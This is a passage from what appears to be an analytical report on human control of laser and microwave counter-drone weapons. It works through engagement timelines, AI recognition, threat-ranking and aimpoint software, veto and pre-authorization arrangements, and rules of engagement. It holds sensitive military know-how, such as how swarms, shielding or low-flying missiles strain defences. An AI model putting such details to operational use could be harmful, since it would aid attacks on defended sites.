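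At 3 seconds per approval, one operator could have approved at most 17 drones during their 53-second flight, so most of even the smallest swarm would have got through. This is the clearest case of a weapon too fast for a person to approve each shot, though the assumed burns are far shorter than those in published tests of weaker lasers. Taylor also found that the choice of targets could make a large difference. When 50 armoured decoys flew in front of 150 bombers, a laser that always shot at the nearest target destroyed four bombers, while one that ignored the decoys destroyed 128. The ship was lost both times, and the laser could ignore the decoys only because the simulation identified them. Even so, a person may contribute more by setting a good targeting rule beforehand than by quickly approving each shot.

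Adding lasers can make the operator the bottleneck. In the original example, three lasers firing without human approval stop 24 drones. With three operators, each approving the next target while a laser fires at the current one, they stop 21. With one operator approving targets for all three, they stop only 12, no more than two lasers would with the same operator. The unit would gain more from a second operator than from the third laser.

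The operator could instead approve the whole group at once. If that takes 7.5 seconds, the three lasers again stop 21 drones, but the operator has only about a third of a second for each. In *Aging and Visual Counting*, adults took about 2 seconds to count eight dots. The operator cannot examine 21 drones in 7.5 seconds, but can check whether they came from the same direction and whether any friendly flight is due. Giving each drone less scrutiny is reasonable if the drones are one group, but dangerous if a stray aircraft is among them.

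A microwave weapon is the extreme case, because it treats the group as one target. If it can reach 1 kilometre, the drones need 25 seconds to come within range, and the crew can use that time to decide without delaying the shot. The crew then has another 17.5 seconds to fire, check the result and fire again. With a shorter range of 500 metres, the crew would have 37.5 seconds to decide but only 5 to correct a failure.

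This works only if a brief shot is enough. *A Multi-physics Simulation Framework for High-power Microwave Counter-unmanned Aerial System Design* (2026) modelled a continuous beam that had to heat a drone's electronics, which took about 1.5 seconds at 20 metres and 6 seconds at 40 metres. If the time keeps rising with the square of the distance, it would take about an hour at 1 kilometre. Strong pulses needed only microseconds. In another model, from *Performance Evaluation of High Power Microwave Systems Against UAVs* (2025), vulnerable drones were almost certain to be affected within milliseconds, but the chance of stopping shielded ones could stay below 50% however long the weapon fired. A crew that suspects shielding should decide early enough to leave time for another weapon. It will also need several shots if the drones do not arrive together. Breaking Defense's *Swarm Wars* describes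 a Pentagon demonstration in which up to 50 drones attacked at once from different directions and at different speeds.

### Mortar rounds and cruise missiles

In the drone example, the time a person has to decide coincides with the time the laser has to fire, but with faster targets the two periods differ. Suppose, for illustration, that a laser reaches 5 kilometres and still needs 5 seconds per target, and that the last safe range is 500 metres for a mortar round and 1 kilometre for a missile, whose wreckage can carry on into the ship. Destroying these targets at that range and in that time would take a much more powerful laser than those now used against small drones.

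| Target | Speed | Detection range | Time before the laser can reach it | Time for the laser to fire | Targets stopped with permission ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortar round | 200 m/s | 3 km | None | 12.5 seconds | 2 |
| Subsonic cruise missile | 250 m/s | 25 km | 80 seconds | 16 seconds | 3 |
| Supersonic sea-skimming missile | 700 m/s | 25 km | 29 seconds | 5.7 seconds | 1 |

The mortar round leaves a person the least time to decide. If an operator takes 3 seconds to approve the first shot, the laser can't destroy the second round until 13 seconds, which is half a second too late, so it stops one round instead of two. But the operator has little to identify, because radar can follow the round's curved path and calculate where it will land, and hobbyists don't fly anything like it. The operator mainly has to judge whether an aircraft is in the way of the beam, and the crew can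 check the airspace before any round is in the air.

The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile for most of its flight. A radar 15 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 25 kilometres away. If the missile is supersonic, it hits the ship about 36 seconds later. The laser cannot reach it for the first 29 of those seconds, so a person can use that time to identify it and authorize the shot. The laser then has 5.7 seconds, which is enough to stop one missile. If two arrive together, one gets through, whether a human or a computer authorized the shot.

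Over hilly land, a subsonic missile might not appear until it is 5 kilometres away. That leaves no waiting time, and identification, approval and firing all have to fit into 16 seconds. The laser could stop three such missiles if it fired without approval, and two with overlapping approvals.

Speed can also make identification easier. An object flying just above the waves towards a ship at twice the speed of sound is very unlikely to be an airliner. A slow drone could belong to almost anybody, but the crew has more time to find out whose it is. Friendly military jets are a dangerous exception because they also fly fast. Americans for Responsible Innovation recounts that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a crew operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado less than ten seconds after detecting it.

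### Ballistic missiles and the boost phase

Ballistic and hypersonic missiles can leave a person more time to decide than a mortar round does. A missile travelling at 3.4 kilometres per second, about ten times the speed of sound, takes 88 seconds to cover 300 kilometres. But it crosses the last few kilometres so fast that the laser in the table would have only 1.2 seconds between the missile coming within reach and passing the last safe range.

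A longer range requires a much bigger laser. By the estimate given earlier, a 300-kilowatt laser with a half-metre mirror could melt through a centimetre of aluminium 20 kilometres away in about 2.5 seconds. At 200 kilometres, the spot would be ten times as wide and cover a hundred times the area, so the burn would take about 250 seconds. A warhead re-entering the atmosphere also carries a heat shield, and a hypersonic glider needs similar protection, so both would resist heating much longer than bare aluminium. At such ranges, the time needed to burn through the target therefore limits present lasers far more than the time a person needs to decide.

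A rocket is more vulnerable in its boost phase, just after launch, when its engine is still burning and its fuel tanks are under load. US plans again include boost-phase defence. Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Boost Phase Missile Defense from Space Virtual Transcript* (2025) lists space-based interceptors for this purpose, and weapons that use no projectile, among the aims of the president's missile-defence plan.

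Suppose a rocket burns for 180 seconds and satellites need 45 seconds to detect and confirm the launch. That leaves 135 seconds to decide whether to fire and to destroy the rocket while it is still burning. An interceptor that has to fly for 100 seconds leaves 35 for the decision. A laser within range that burned through the rocket in 10 seconds would leave 125, so in this case a faster weapon would give people more time to decide. But an attacker could remove that advantage by launching ten rockets together. The laser would need at least 100 seconds to destroy them all, which would again leave at most 35 for the decision.

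In those seconds someone would have to determine that the rocket was part of an attack and not a satellite launch or a test, and then accept the risk of war with the country that launched it. There would hardly be time to ask the president for permission. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded in 2012 that the commander on the spot must already have authorization from the highest level to launch an interceptor as soon as a rocket is detected. The most important human decision would therefore come before the rocket was launched, when nobody knew which rocket it would apply to.

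### Which attacks are too fast for a person

An attack is too fast for a person if the time left after the weapon does its own work is shorter than a competent judgment takes. On the figures above, a prepared operator has enough time to judge one drone at 2 kilometres, which leaves 37.5 seconds, or a supersonic missile on the horizon, which leaves about 29. A drone that appears at 600 metres leaves only 2.5 seconds, which is too little. The rocket-propelled grenades that some armoured vehicles intercept within milliseconds also leave too little time. If a laser needs less than a second for each drone, a person can't approve dozens of them one by one fast enough, but may have time to approve them as a group.

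Many other attacks would succeed only because the procedure for approving a shot is slow. If the operator in the drone example had to telephone a headquarters and wait 60 seconds for an answer, every drone would get through. An operator with the authority to decide on the spot would let through one of the eight drones that the laser could have stopped. A commander could remove this difference by delegating the decision to the operator instead of to a machine, because the extra delay comes from the procedure and not from the limits of human thought.

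Operators may also spend much of their time on tasks other than deciding whether to fire. *NPS Develops AI Solution to Automate Drone Defense with High Energy Lasers* (Linehan, 2025) describes an operator who compares the image with a reference to identify the type of drone, works out which way it is facing, and then finds its weak spot. The operator repeats these steps for every drone, and they take longer in haze or at long range. *NSWC Dahlgren Division Engineers Develop Decision Aid* (NAVSEA, 2021) reports that 26 service members in a US Navy experiment neutralized simulated targets significantly faster and more accurately when software suggested the aimpoint, but it gives no times in seconds.

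Training and information also matter. In *Short Range Air Defense (SHORAD) Engagement Performance Criteria Development and Validation*, Barber (1990) found that the performance of crews using older air-defence weapons in US Army field tests varied with their experience and the difficulty of the scenario. In earlier tests in the same programme, crews performed best with simple displays that showed only essential information, and worse when commanders sent conflicting messages. A unit that wants to save seconds can therefore start by improving its sensors, displays and aiming, so that the operator has more time to find out whose drone it is.

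## What AI does between detection and firing

Before a laser fires, a person or a program has to identify what the radar has found, judge how urgent it is, choose a suitable weapon and decide where to aim the beam. Software can help with all of these tasks, but how much this reduces human control depends on the task. The laser usually hits the right drone in the wrong place if aiming software makes a mistake, but it may hit the wrong drone if identification software does.

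Aiming and tracking are execution functions, because they carry out a choice a person has already made. Identification, ranking and target selection are selection functions, because they shape or replace that choice. Some steps involve both functions.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | A typical failure | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining sensors | Radar, radio and camera data | One track for each object | One object's signal ends up on another's track | Selection |
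| Recognition | Images, echoes, flight path | A label and a confidence score | An unfamiliar object gets a familiar label | Selection |
| Ranking | Labels, positions, speeds | An ordered list of threats | The most dangerous drone is too far down | Selection |
| Matching a weapon | Target, distance, weapons available | A suggested weapon and its settings | A jammer for a drone with no radio link | Both |
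| Estimating orientation | Camera image, radar cue | The angles at which the drone is turned | Left and right change places | Execution |
| Choosing the aimpoint | Drone type, orientation | A spot on the drone | A spot that the beam cannot reach | Mostly execution |
| Holding the aimpoint | A stream of images | Small mirror movements | The beam slides off, or onto another drone | Execution |
| Assessment | Images and track during and after the shot | Beaten or not beaten | A diving drone looks like a falling one | Both |

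### Telling a drone from a bird

Radar measures distance and speed but shows little of an object's shape, while a camera shows shape but measures distance and speed poorly. A radio receiver can pick up the link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that follows a stored route may transmit nothing. Fusion software has to work out which measurements come from the same object. At three kilometres, a one-degree error in a radio receiver's bearing shifts the apparent position of a drone by about 50 metres. So if a friendly drone and a hostile one are flying 30 metres apart, the software may attach the friendly signal to the wrong track, and every later step will rely on that mistake.

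Recognition software then labels the track. At long range, it often has little detail to work with. A drone 30 centimetres wide, seen from three kilometres by a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 2-degree view, is between five and six pixels wide, and so is a bird with the same wingspan. A narrower view shows more detail, but another sensor first has to find the object. Movement also helps, since birds flap and balloons drift with the wind. *UAVDB* (2024), which presents a collection of drone images, notes that most others mainly show large drones from the ground or at short range. In real surveillance, drones are usually small, distant and often partly hidden, so accuracy measured on those collections is probably higher than the software would achieve in use.

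Bad images can also change which detection software performs best, so a buyer who compares scores only on clean images may choose the wrong detector. Loukovitis, Karampinis and Voulodimos (2025), in *Fast Post-Hoc Confidence Fusion for 3-Class Open-Set Aerial Object Detection*, tested 13 detectors, including versions of their own, on images of flying objects seen from the air, and then on images altered to imitate bad weather and sensor faults. They used average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards a detector for finding objects and penalizes false detections. YOLOX had the best score on clean images but fell from 69.3 to 43.8 on the altered ones. YOLOv5, an older detector, fell only from 64.6 to 53.5.

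Speed is much less of a problem. The researchers' own software processed 27 images a second, or one every 37 milliseconds. That is about an eightieth of the 3 seconds allowed earlier for human approval.

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if drones are rare. Suppose a radar picks up 1,000 birds and two drones in a day, and the software recognizes both drones but mistakes 1% of the birds for drones. Ten of its 12 alarms would be birds, so the operator would be right to doubt each one.

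### What a confidence score leaves out

Recognition software usually attaches a confidence score to its label, and an operator may read "drone, 93%" as a 93% chance that the object is a drone. That reading can be badly wrong if the training data included no objects of that kind.

Suppose the software has only three labels, drone, bird and aeroplane, and a balloon drifts into view. (A laser in Texas hit a balloon in 2026.) The software gives each label a raw score, say 4 for drone, 1 for bird and 0.5 for aeroplane. A common formula, called softmax, turns the raw scores into percentages:

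share of a label = e^(its raw score) ÷ the sum of e^(raw score) over all labels

"Drone" gets 93%, and the other two labels share the remaining 7%. "Balloon" gets nothing because the software has no such label. Raw scores of −1, −4 and −4.5 would give the same percentages, even though every label fits much less well. The 93% therefore measures only how much better "drone" fits than the other two labels. Some detectors avoid this problem by scoring each label separately. But if the training images included no balloons, training did not ensure that a balloon would score low as a drone.

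Loukovitis and colleagues tried to make software recognize unfamiliar objects. They added a small network that combines several measures of uncertainty to sort detections into known objects, unknown objects and background. In one of their examples, an aeroplane is a known object and a drone is an unknown one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector's ordinary confidence score separated these groups with a result of 0.86 on images from real flights, but only 0.64 on a more varied collection of everyday photographs. The added network reached 0.91 and 0.89.

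This is an improvement, but the added network was trained on examples of the same "unknown" objects that it later had to recognize. When Loukovitis and colleagues trained it for the flight images using unknown objects from everyday photographs, it still separated unknown objects from background very well, at 0.95, but separated them from known objects much less well, at 0.72. A crew needs that second distinction when something new appears over a base, and nobody can collect training examples of an unexpected object in advance.

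A warning that an object is unknown helps a drone's autopilot more than it helps an air-defence crew. The autopilot can safely steer around the object, but the crew has no equally safe option, because both firing and holding fire may be mistakes. Treating unknown objects as hostile would remove most of the warning's benefit.

### How a label can choose the target

Battle management software takes the labelled tracks, ranks them by threat and may suggest a weapon for each. This ranking can effectively determine what is shot at before the operator is asked to approve, so requiring approval for every shot does not guarantee the operator full control.

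Suppose the software calculates priority as a weight divided by the number of seconds left to stop the object. The weight is 3 for an object labelled "hostile" and 1 for one labelled "unknown". Two drones are approaching. One is an attack drone that the software has labelled "unknown", and the crew has 15 seconds to stop it. The other is a friendly inspection drone with a broken transmitter, labelled "hostile", and the crew has 40 seconds to stop it. The laser needs 10 seconds per target, including the operator's approval.

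| Drone | Label | Time left | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly inspection drone | Hostile | 40 seconds | 3 ÷ 40 = 0.075 |
| Attack drone | Unknown | 15 seconds | 1 ÷ 15 = 0.067 |

The friendly drone is at the top of the list, probably in red. The operator approves the shot, and the laser destroys it in 10 seconds. The attack drone is now 5 seconds away, too close for the laser to stop. If the software had ranked the drones by time alone, the laser would have destroyed the attack drone first. The crew would then have had 30 seconds left for the other drone, enough to spend 20 seconds finding out whose it was and still have time to fire.

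The operator could have refused the first shot, so a human formally made the decision. But the operator's reason for firing came from the label, and the order of the list left no time to check that label. People also tend to over-trust automated advice, which makes a refusal even less likely. The person who set the weight at 3 also helped choose the target, perhaps years earlier and without thinking of inspection drones.

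A label can also remove an object from consideration. If the software labels a drone "bird" and hides birds to keep the screen clear, the operator has nothing to approve or refuse. A veto cannot correct this mistake because it only stops shots the system proposes.

The word "hostile" causes some of the trouble because it presents a conclusion as an observation. Heath's *UAV Pose Estimation via Convolution Neural Networks*, a student project at the US Naval Academy, describes classification as the step that determines whether a drone is friendly or hostile. But a drone's type alone cannot determine that. The Reaper, a large drone used in much of the research described below, is an American aircraft, so one correctly recognized by a US crew's software would usually be friendly. A label such as "quadcopter, no friendly signal, heading for the fuel store" would take longer to read, but it would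 give the operator something to check.

An operator facing dozens of drones still needs some rule for ranking them, and in Taylor's simulation a good rule greatly increased the number of bombers destroyed. The operator has more control if a person chose the rule deliberately, and if the crew can see why a drone is at the top of the ranking and move it down.

Software that matches weapons to targets can influence the choice of targets less visibly. When it suggests a laser instead of a gun, it mostly affects how to stop a drone that someone has already chosen. When it adjusts a microwave weapon's settings, it can also change which drones are hit. *Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey of drone defences, describes deep learning that analyses how a swarm behaves and adjusts the weapon's power and reach. If the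 software quadruples the power and so doubles the range, the volume of air in which similar electronics fail grows eightfold and may now include a friendly drone that was outside it. The operator should therefore approve the area affected as well as the target.

### Finding the weak spot

The most detailed public research on automatic aiming comes from the Naval Postgraduate School in California, which worked with the Navy's Dahlgren laboratory, Lockheed Martin, Boeing and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Linehan describes the goal as software that classifies the drone, estimates its orientation ("pose"), chooses the aimpoint and holds the beam there while the operator supervises.

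The researchers needed thousands of images of a drone at known angles, which would be very hard to collect in flight, so they built a miniature range. The Air Force laboratory 3D-printed titanium models of a Reaper drone, and motors turn a model about three axes. Mirrors and lenses make the model appear through the laser's telescope as a full-sized aircraft about 5 kilometres away. Each image is labelled with the model's angle, which is known from the motors' positions.

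Herrera, Kim and colleagues published measured errors from an early version in *Deep Learning Based Object Attitude Estimation* (2022). They retrained the last layer of a network already trained to recognize everyday objects, using 1,684 images of a model drone, and tested it on 421 other images. They then added a Kalman filter, which combines each new estimate with a prediction based on how the drone has been turning.

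| Angle | Typical error, network alone | Typical error with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch (nose up or down) | 6.51° | 1.36° |
| Roll (banking) | 2.74° | 1.20° |
| Yaw (nose left or right) | 2.51° | 1.52° |

These errors matter because the software calculates the aimpoint from the angles. A Reaper is about 11 metres long, so its nose is roughly 5.5 metres from its centre. Seen from the side, a pitch error of 6.51 degrees puts the calculated position of the nose about 63 centimetres off, while an error of 1.36 degrees puts it about 13 centimetres off. The laser spot in the earlier example was 5 centimetres wide, so the larger error is a clear miss, and the filter brings the aim much closer to usable, though still not precise. On a quadcopter 30 centimetres across, even the larger error would move a point on the edge by less than 2 centimetres.

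Herrera and colleagues photographed the model against black velvet and left images distorted by turbulent air for later work. Their results therefore measure how well the method works with a clear view, which a laser crew looking through 5 kilometres of warm air will rarely have.

Later versions first locate recognizable points on the drone, such as the nose, tail and wingtips. The software compares their positions in the flat image with a three-dimensional model of the drone, calculates the pose that would produce that image, and places the aimpoint. Heath (2022), in *Target Pose Estimation via Deep Learning for Military Systems*, tested this sequence on images with added backgrounds and turbulence.

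The data sets also grew. Lockheed Martin generated 100,000 synthetic images of the Reaper, and the school made 77,077 with its miniature range. The team trained one model on each set and one on both. Linehan reports that the model trained only on images from the range made the smallest errors. He calls these images "real-world", but they show a miniature drone in a laboratory. Brij Agrawal, who leads the school's team, says the researchers typically train on 80% of a data set and test on the other 20%. Such a test measures how well the software handles more images of the same kind, but gives little indication of how it would handle a different drone or the same drone in rain.

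### Mirror images and unfamiliar drones

The most persistent error has been confusion between left and right. At long range, an infrared image of a drone is little more than a silhouette, and a Reaper flying towards the laser has the same silhouette as one flying away. *Target Pose Estimation Using Deep Learning* (Nwokogba, 2023) used 600,000 synthetic images and the 77,077 from the range, covering six types of drone. The network estimated pose well overall but still often confused left with right because the drones are symmetrical. *Utilizing the HRNet Algorithm for Aimpoint Selection and Pose Estimation* (Gaines, 2024) found that the same network located the key points very accurately, but the calculated pose could still have the left and right wings swapped. Filtering the results afterwards helped significantly.

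The swap may hardly matter if the aimpoint is the nose, but if the aimpoint is on one side of the fuselage, the software may direct the beam at a spot on the far side, which the laser cannot reach.

The team also used radar to resolve the ambiguity, since radar can show whether a drone is approaching or moving away. For training, however, they simulated the radar signal from the correct pose in each image, so it was probably more reliable than a real radar signal would be. The method also suits a Reaper better than a quadcopter. A Reaper flies nose first, but a quadcopter can hover or fly sideways, so its direction of travel is a much weaker guide to which way it is facing.

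Unfamiliar drones are a problem for aiming as well as for recognition. Agrawal (2025), in *Application of AI for Automatic Aimpoint Selection for HEL*, found significantly larger errors for a target that was absent from the training data. The estimates also varied more when the network processed the same image repeatedly, each time with a different random set of its connections switched off. Hooker (2024), in *Deep Learning Model Uncertainty Estimation Using Monte Carlo Dropout*, showed that this variation rises with the size of the error and proposed a limit above which the crew should not trust the estimated pose.

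A limit of this kind seems more useful than a confidence score alone, because it sets a clear point at which the system returns aiming to a person. But a network can give nearly the same wrong answer every time, and the operator who takes over needs several seconds, which may not be available during a swarm attack. The limit also applies only to doubt about the drone's orientation, and software may be quite certain of that when nobody knows who owns the drone.

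The aiming software's speed is less clear than its accuracy. Eric Montag, an imaging scientist at Dahlgren, told Linehan in early 2025 that the model was running "in real-time" inside the laboratory's tracking system, but gave no figure. He was planning a demonstration that year in which a vehicle-mounted laser system, HELEX, would choose aimpoints automatically without having to fire. Such a test can show whether the software picks the intended spot and stays on it, but not whether the drone fails sooner as a result. Outside the school, even close-range work is fairly recent. In *Real-time visual pose estimation*, Rey, Moras and colleagues tested pose software on a drone at up to 10 metres and noted that nobody had thoroughly studied longer ranges.

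Linehan writes that HELEX's tracking system will be "semi-autonomous", with the operator "on-the-loop". Both terms refer here to aiming, so they don't show who decides that the drone is a target.

Choosing the aimpoint also involves judging the risk to people on the ground. Burning through a wing may bring a drone down almost at once, while damaging its camera may leave it flying blind towards a town. Heating an explosive charge may set it off in the air. A commander can set rules in advance, such as excluding certain aimpoints when a drone is over houses, and the software can then apply them faster than an operator could.

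### Holding the beam and judging the result

In the school's earlier system, software kept the telescope pointed at the centre of the drone, but an operator had to steer the beam to the aimpoint and correct it as the drone turned. At 27 images a second, a drone crossing the view at 40 metres per second moves about 1.5 metres between images. The tracking software must therefore predict this movement or use a faster camera, and fast-steering mirrors make the corrections. Nobody could make these corrections by hand with centimetre accuracy, so automating them takes no meaningful decision away from the operator.

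The exception is an execution error that changes the target, which happens when the track jumps to another object. If two drones cross in front of the camera, the software may follow the wrong one afterwards and keep the beam on one that nobody approved as a target. A system can guard against this by cutting off the beam whenever the track becomes uncertain and asking the operator to confirm the target again. Each interruption lets the heated spot cool, so a cautious setting will let through some drones that the laser would otherwise have stopped.

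Assessment software looks for signs that the drone is disabled, such as a broken wing, a tumbling motion or a sudden loss of height. But an attack drone may also lose height suddenly because it is diving at its target. If the software mistakes the dive for a fall, the laser turns away from a drone that is about to hit the base. If it mistakes a fall for a dive and keeps the beam on the wreck for another 5 seconds, the laser in the earlier example loses time it could have used to stop one more drone.

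## The points at which a person can authorize or stop an engagement

An operator may approve every shot, or a commander may give permission hours before an attack and leave the rest to software. Arrangements differ mainly in what the person knows when deciding and what they can still prevent afterwards. The table lists five, from the closest control to the most distant.

| Arrangement | What the person knows | What the person can still prevent | Time needed | How it fails |
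|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization of each shot | What one target looks like and where it is | Any shot | About 3 seconds per target | The operator approves whatever the screen recommends, or runs out of time |
| Authorization of a defined group | Where the group came from, how it moves and its rough size | Shots at anything outside the group | One decision of perhaps 5 to 20 seconds | A stray aircraft is in the group |
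| Automatic firing with a veto | Whatever a supervisor notices while the weapon works | The next shot, or the rest of a long burn | No delay to firing, but seconds to notice a mistake | The supervisor notices too late |
| Pre-authorization within limits | The expected threat and planned flights, but no actual target | Shots outside the limits | Minutes or hours before the attack, none during it | Something changes after the order |
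| Activation alone | The general threat | Only what would happen after someone switches the weapon off | About a second | The built-in settings do not suit the place |

A unit can combine these arrangements. A commander may, for example, pre-authorize firing within limits and also post a supervisor with a veto.

How much a person knows about what a weapon will fire at depends on when they activate it. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. Like other ship and base defences, it is exempt from the extra senior review in US policy. A person normally controls the gun directly but can switch it to an automatic mode if there are too many threats to track. Horowitz counts two human judgments, the command decision to use the gun to protect the ship and the operator's decision to switch modes. An operator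 who switches modes with missiles already on the radar knows much more about what the gun will fire at than one who leaves it in automatic mode overnight.

### Thirty drones and a medical helicopter

Suppose 30 small drones fly towards a base in a group 100 metres wide. As in the earlier example, they fly at 40 metres per second, the radar detects them at 2 kilometres, and the defenders have 42.5 seconds to stop them. A medical helicopter flying at 60 metres per second is about to cross behind them, 2 kilometres from the base. Its transmitter has failed, so it is not broadcasting its position. The software has labelled the helicopter a large drone and put it third on the target list because of its size.

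The base first defends itself with a laser that needs 5 seconds per target, so it can stop eight drones at most.

An operator who authorizes each shot sees a cabin and a rotor in the third camera image and refuses to fire. The refusal wastes no firing time because the laser is still engaging an earlier target. The laser stops seven drones, as many as it would have without the helicopter. But the operator may still not notice the danger when the helicopter passes behind a drone. The U.S. Navy describes an operator who picks up a drone with a wide-view infrared sensor and then follows it through the laser's high-magnification telescope. The telescope's narrow view helps the operator identify the drone but shows very little of the sky around it.

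If the operator authorizes the group in a single decision that takes 7.5 seconds, the laser again stops seven drones. The helicopter is still about a kilometre to one side, so the operator would exclude it by drawing a line around the drones on the screen but include it by selecting every entry on the list. If the approval covers 30 particular tracks, the helicopter stays excluded, but if it covers everything in that part of the sky, the helicopter becomes a target when it flies in behind the drones. The last burn begins 30 seconds after the approval.

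With automatic firing and a veto, the laser starts at once and turns to the helicopter after 10 seconds. If the display marks each target one turn ahead, the supervisor has 5 seconds to recognize the helicopter and remove it from the list. The laser then stops eight drones. If the display shows the target only when the beam is on it, the supervisor may stop firing in time to save the helicopter, but the beam may already have injured the pilot's eyes.

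Suppose that at dusk, before anyone had called for the helicopter, the commander pre-authorized the laser to fire up to ten shots until dawn at small drones flying below 150 metres and slower than 50 metres per second. The speed limit protects the helicopter despite the wrong label, because radar measures speed directly. Limits on speed, height and position are therefore more reliable than a limit on target type, which depends on recognition software. This protection ends when the helicopter slows down and descends to land. The limits also apply only to targets, so they do not stop the beam from passing a drone and reaching the helicopter behind it.

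If a person only activates the system, nothing removes the helicopter from the list. The laser engages seven drones and the helicopter. It stops no more drones than it did when an operator approved every shot.

A faster laser would change this comparison. If it needed 1 second per target, it would stop all 30 drones with activation alone. An operator who approved each shot would have time only to approve 12 and refuse the helicopter. But an operator who approved the group in 7.5 seconds would also stop all 30 drones, and could leave the helicopter out. Group authorization therefore seems the best of the five arrangements for fast lasers, provided the operator can see which aircraft belong to the group.

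### How long a veto stays useful

Laser Wars' *The Army Finally Has a Real Path to Fielding Laser Weapons* describes the US Army's draft requirement for its next laser, which includes three firing patterns that would give a supervisor very different chances to veto a shot. The table assumes that a supervisor needs 3 seconds from the start of a mistaken shot to recognize the mistake and stop the beam.

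| Pattern | Average gap between shots | Share of the mistaken shot already delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 30 one-second shots a minute | 1 second | All of it, and the next shot is over too |
| 6 nine-second shots a minute | 1 second | One third |
| 3 seventeen-second shots a minute | 3 seconds | 18% |

The Army wants the one-second pattern for dense attacks, which are also when a supervisor is most likely to miss something. Laser Wars mentions a two-second recovery between shots, but 30 one-second shots fit into a minute only if the gaps average one second. Neither gap is long enough to examine a new target, so the supervisor would have to look several targets ahead.

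Besides a working stop button, a veto requires an operator who can judge the system's choice of target. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) studied 28 air-defence systems and set three conditions for real control over a targeting decision: the operator must understand how the system chooses targets, understand the situation, and be able to question the system's choice. They add that the operator should be able to abort. The supervisor in the example can abort at any time, but the label "large drone, priority 3" gives no reason to do so, while a camera image beside it would.

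### The same attack with a microwave weapon

If the base instead has a microwave weapon with a cone 10 degrees wide and a range of 1 kilometre, the drones come within reach after 25 seconds. One shot can disable all 30 if they are unshielded. The helicopter is in the cone from 23 to 29 seconds, so it is inside when the weapon can first hit the drones.

The helicopter is twice as far away as the drones, so it would receive a quarter of the power density, which may still endanger its electronics. According to the Jerusalem Post, Epirus says its Leonidas beam poses no risk to anything walking or flying through it. This cannot be true of a weapon that brings down drones, though it may be true for people and well-shielded aircraft. Epirus' *Leonidas Family Product Brief* (2024) advertises "software-controlled safe zones to protect friendly personnel and assets", which suggests that some friendly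 equipment needs protection. A crew should not rely on Epirus' assurance when a patient would be in the beam.

In this case, authorizing each shot is nearly the same as authorizing the group, because one shot covers the whole group. The operator has 25 seconds to check the cone, including the sky behind the drones. If the operator notices the helicopter, they can wait 4 seconds for it to leave. The drones are then 840 metres away and still fit inside the cone, and 13.5 seconds remain to fire and, if necessary, try again. The two arrangements differ only if the weapon needs several pulses. A group approval may then cover all of them, even though an aircraft that was outside the cone for the first pulse may be inside it for the tenth.

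A supervisor has to veto a shot before the pulse starts, because the pulse ends long before a person could react. This holds even though Epirus describes Leonidas as a "long-pulse" weapon, since a pulse 1,000 times as long as the one assumed earlier would still be far too short. If the system in the example fires as soon as the drones are within reach, the supervisor has 2 seconds to veto the shot after the helicopter enters the cone. That is enough for someone who has been following the helicopter, but probably too little for someone who has only just noticed it. A 10-second countdown that shows where every aircraft will be at the moment of firing would give the supervisor a much better chance.

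Pre-authorization needs different limits for a microwave weapon. A limit of ten shots restricts a laser to ten targets at most, but it could let a microwave weapon hit several hundred. The speed limit that kept the laser from targeting the helicopter does not help here, because the microwave weapon is aimed at the drones and the helicopter is in the way. A better rule would block firing whenever the cone contains anything that does not meet the conditions. The helicopter flies too fast to meet them, so the weapon would not fire until the helicopter had left the cone.

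If a person only activates the weapon and there is no such rule, it fires after 25 seconds, while the helicopter is in the cone. A 4-second wait would avoid this without letting any drone through.

### Rules of engagement and weapons control status

Rules of engagement are a commander's standing orders on when and how a unit may use force. Air defence units apply them through a weapons control status, which has three settings. The U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023) defines these settings for drones as follows.

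| Status | What the crew may engage | What it means for the helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Any drone not positively identified as friendly | At risk if the crew takes it for a drone |
| Weapons tight | Only drones identified as hostile | At risk if the crew also takes it for hostile |
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on the order of a proper authority | At risk if the crew thinks it is attacking |

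The weapons control status determines whether a crew may fire at an aircraft it cannot identify as friendly or hostile. The crew may fire under weapons free but not under weapons tight. According to the manual, many friendly drones cannot answer an electronic identification signal and look the same as hostile ones, so weapons free is particularly dangerous for them. A commander can set the status separately for each weapon, part of the airspace or type of aircraft, so a base could keep its laser at weapons tight and its microwave weapon at weapons hold when a helicopter is due.

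Weapons tight is the normal status, according to the U.S. Army's 2022 manual on short-range air defence. Under it, whoever declares an aircraft hostile comes close to authorizing the shot. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) separates the authority to identify a target from the authorities to commit a weapon to it and to engage it. Commanders can delegate all three. But if a crew simply accepts its software's "hostile" label, the authority to identify has in effect passed to the software, even though no one decided to delegate it.

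Delegating the authority to engage saves time but can lead to mistakes. The Army's counter-drone manual tells units to weigh a quicker response against the risk of shooting down friendly drones. Its air-defence manual says this authority normally lies with the commander responsible for air defence across a theatre of war, but can be delegated as far down as the leader of a single team. Bases inside the United States also have to coordinate with civilian agencies, which the Air Force warns can delay a response if nobody has planned for it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet C-UAS Policy in the US Homeland* gives commanders 60 days to issue procedures for their installations. Those procedures could specify whom the crew has to call about a helicopter and whether the crew may fire if nobody answers.

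The Army already uses similar arrangements between people. In its centralized mode, a higher headquarters authorizes each engagement. In the decentralized mode, headquarters watches and steps in only when necessary, like a supervisor with a veto. In the mode called "autonomous," a human crew that has lost contact with headquarters decides by the latest rules it received. In all three modes, the crew can look at the target before firing, a final check that an automatic weapon under the same orders lacks unless someone adds it.

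Orders to stop also need adapting for lasers. The Army distinguishes "hold fire", an emergency order that should stop even missiles in flight if possible, from "cease engagement", which lets missiles in flight continue. A laser has nothing in flight, so "hold fire" must mean that the crew shuts off the beam immediately. "Cease engagement" could mean the same, or it could let the crew finish the current burn. A unit should decide which beforehand, because in the helicopter's case finishing the burn could add several seconds of laser light.

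### Identification signals and no-fire sectors

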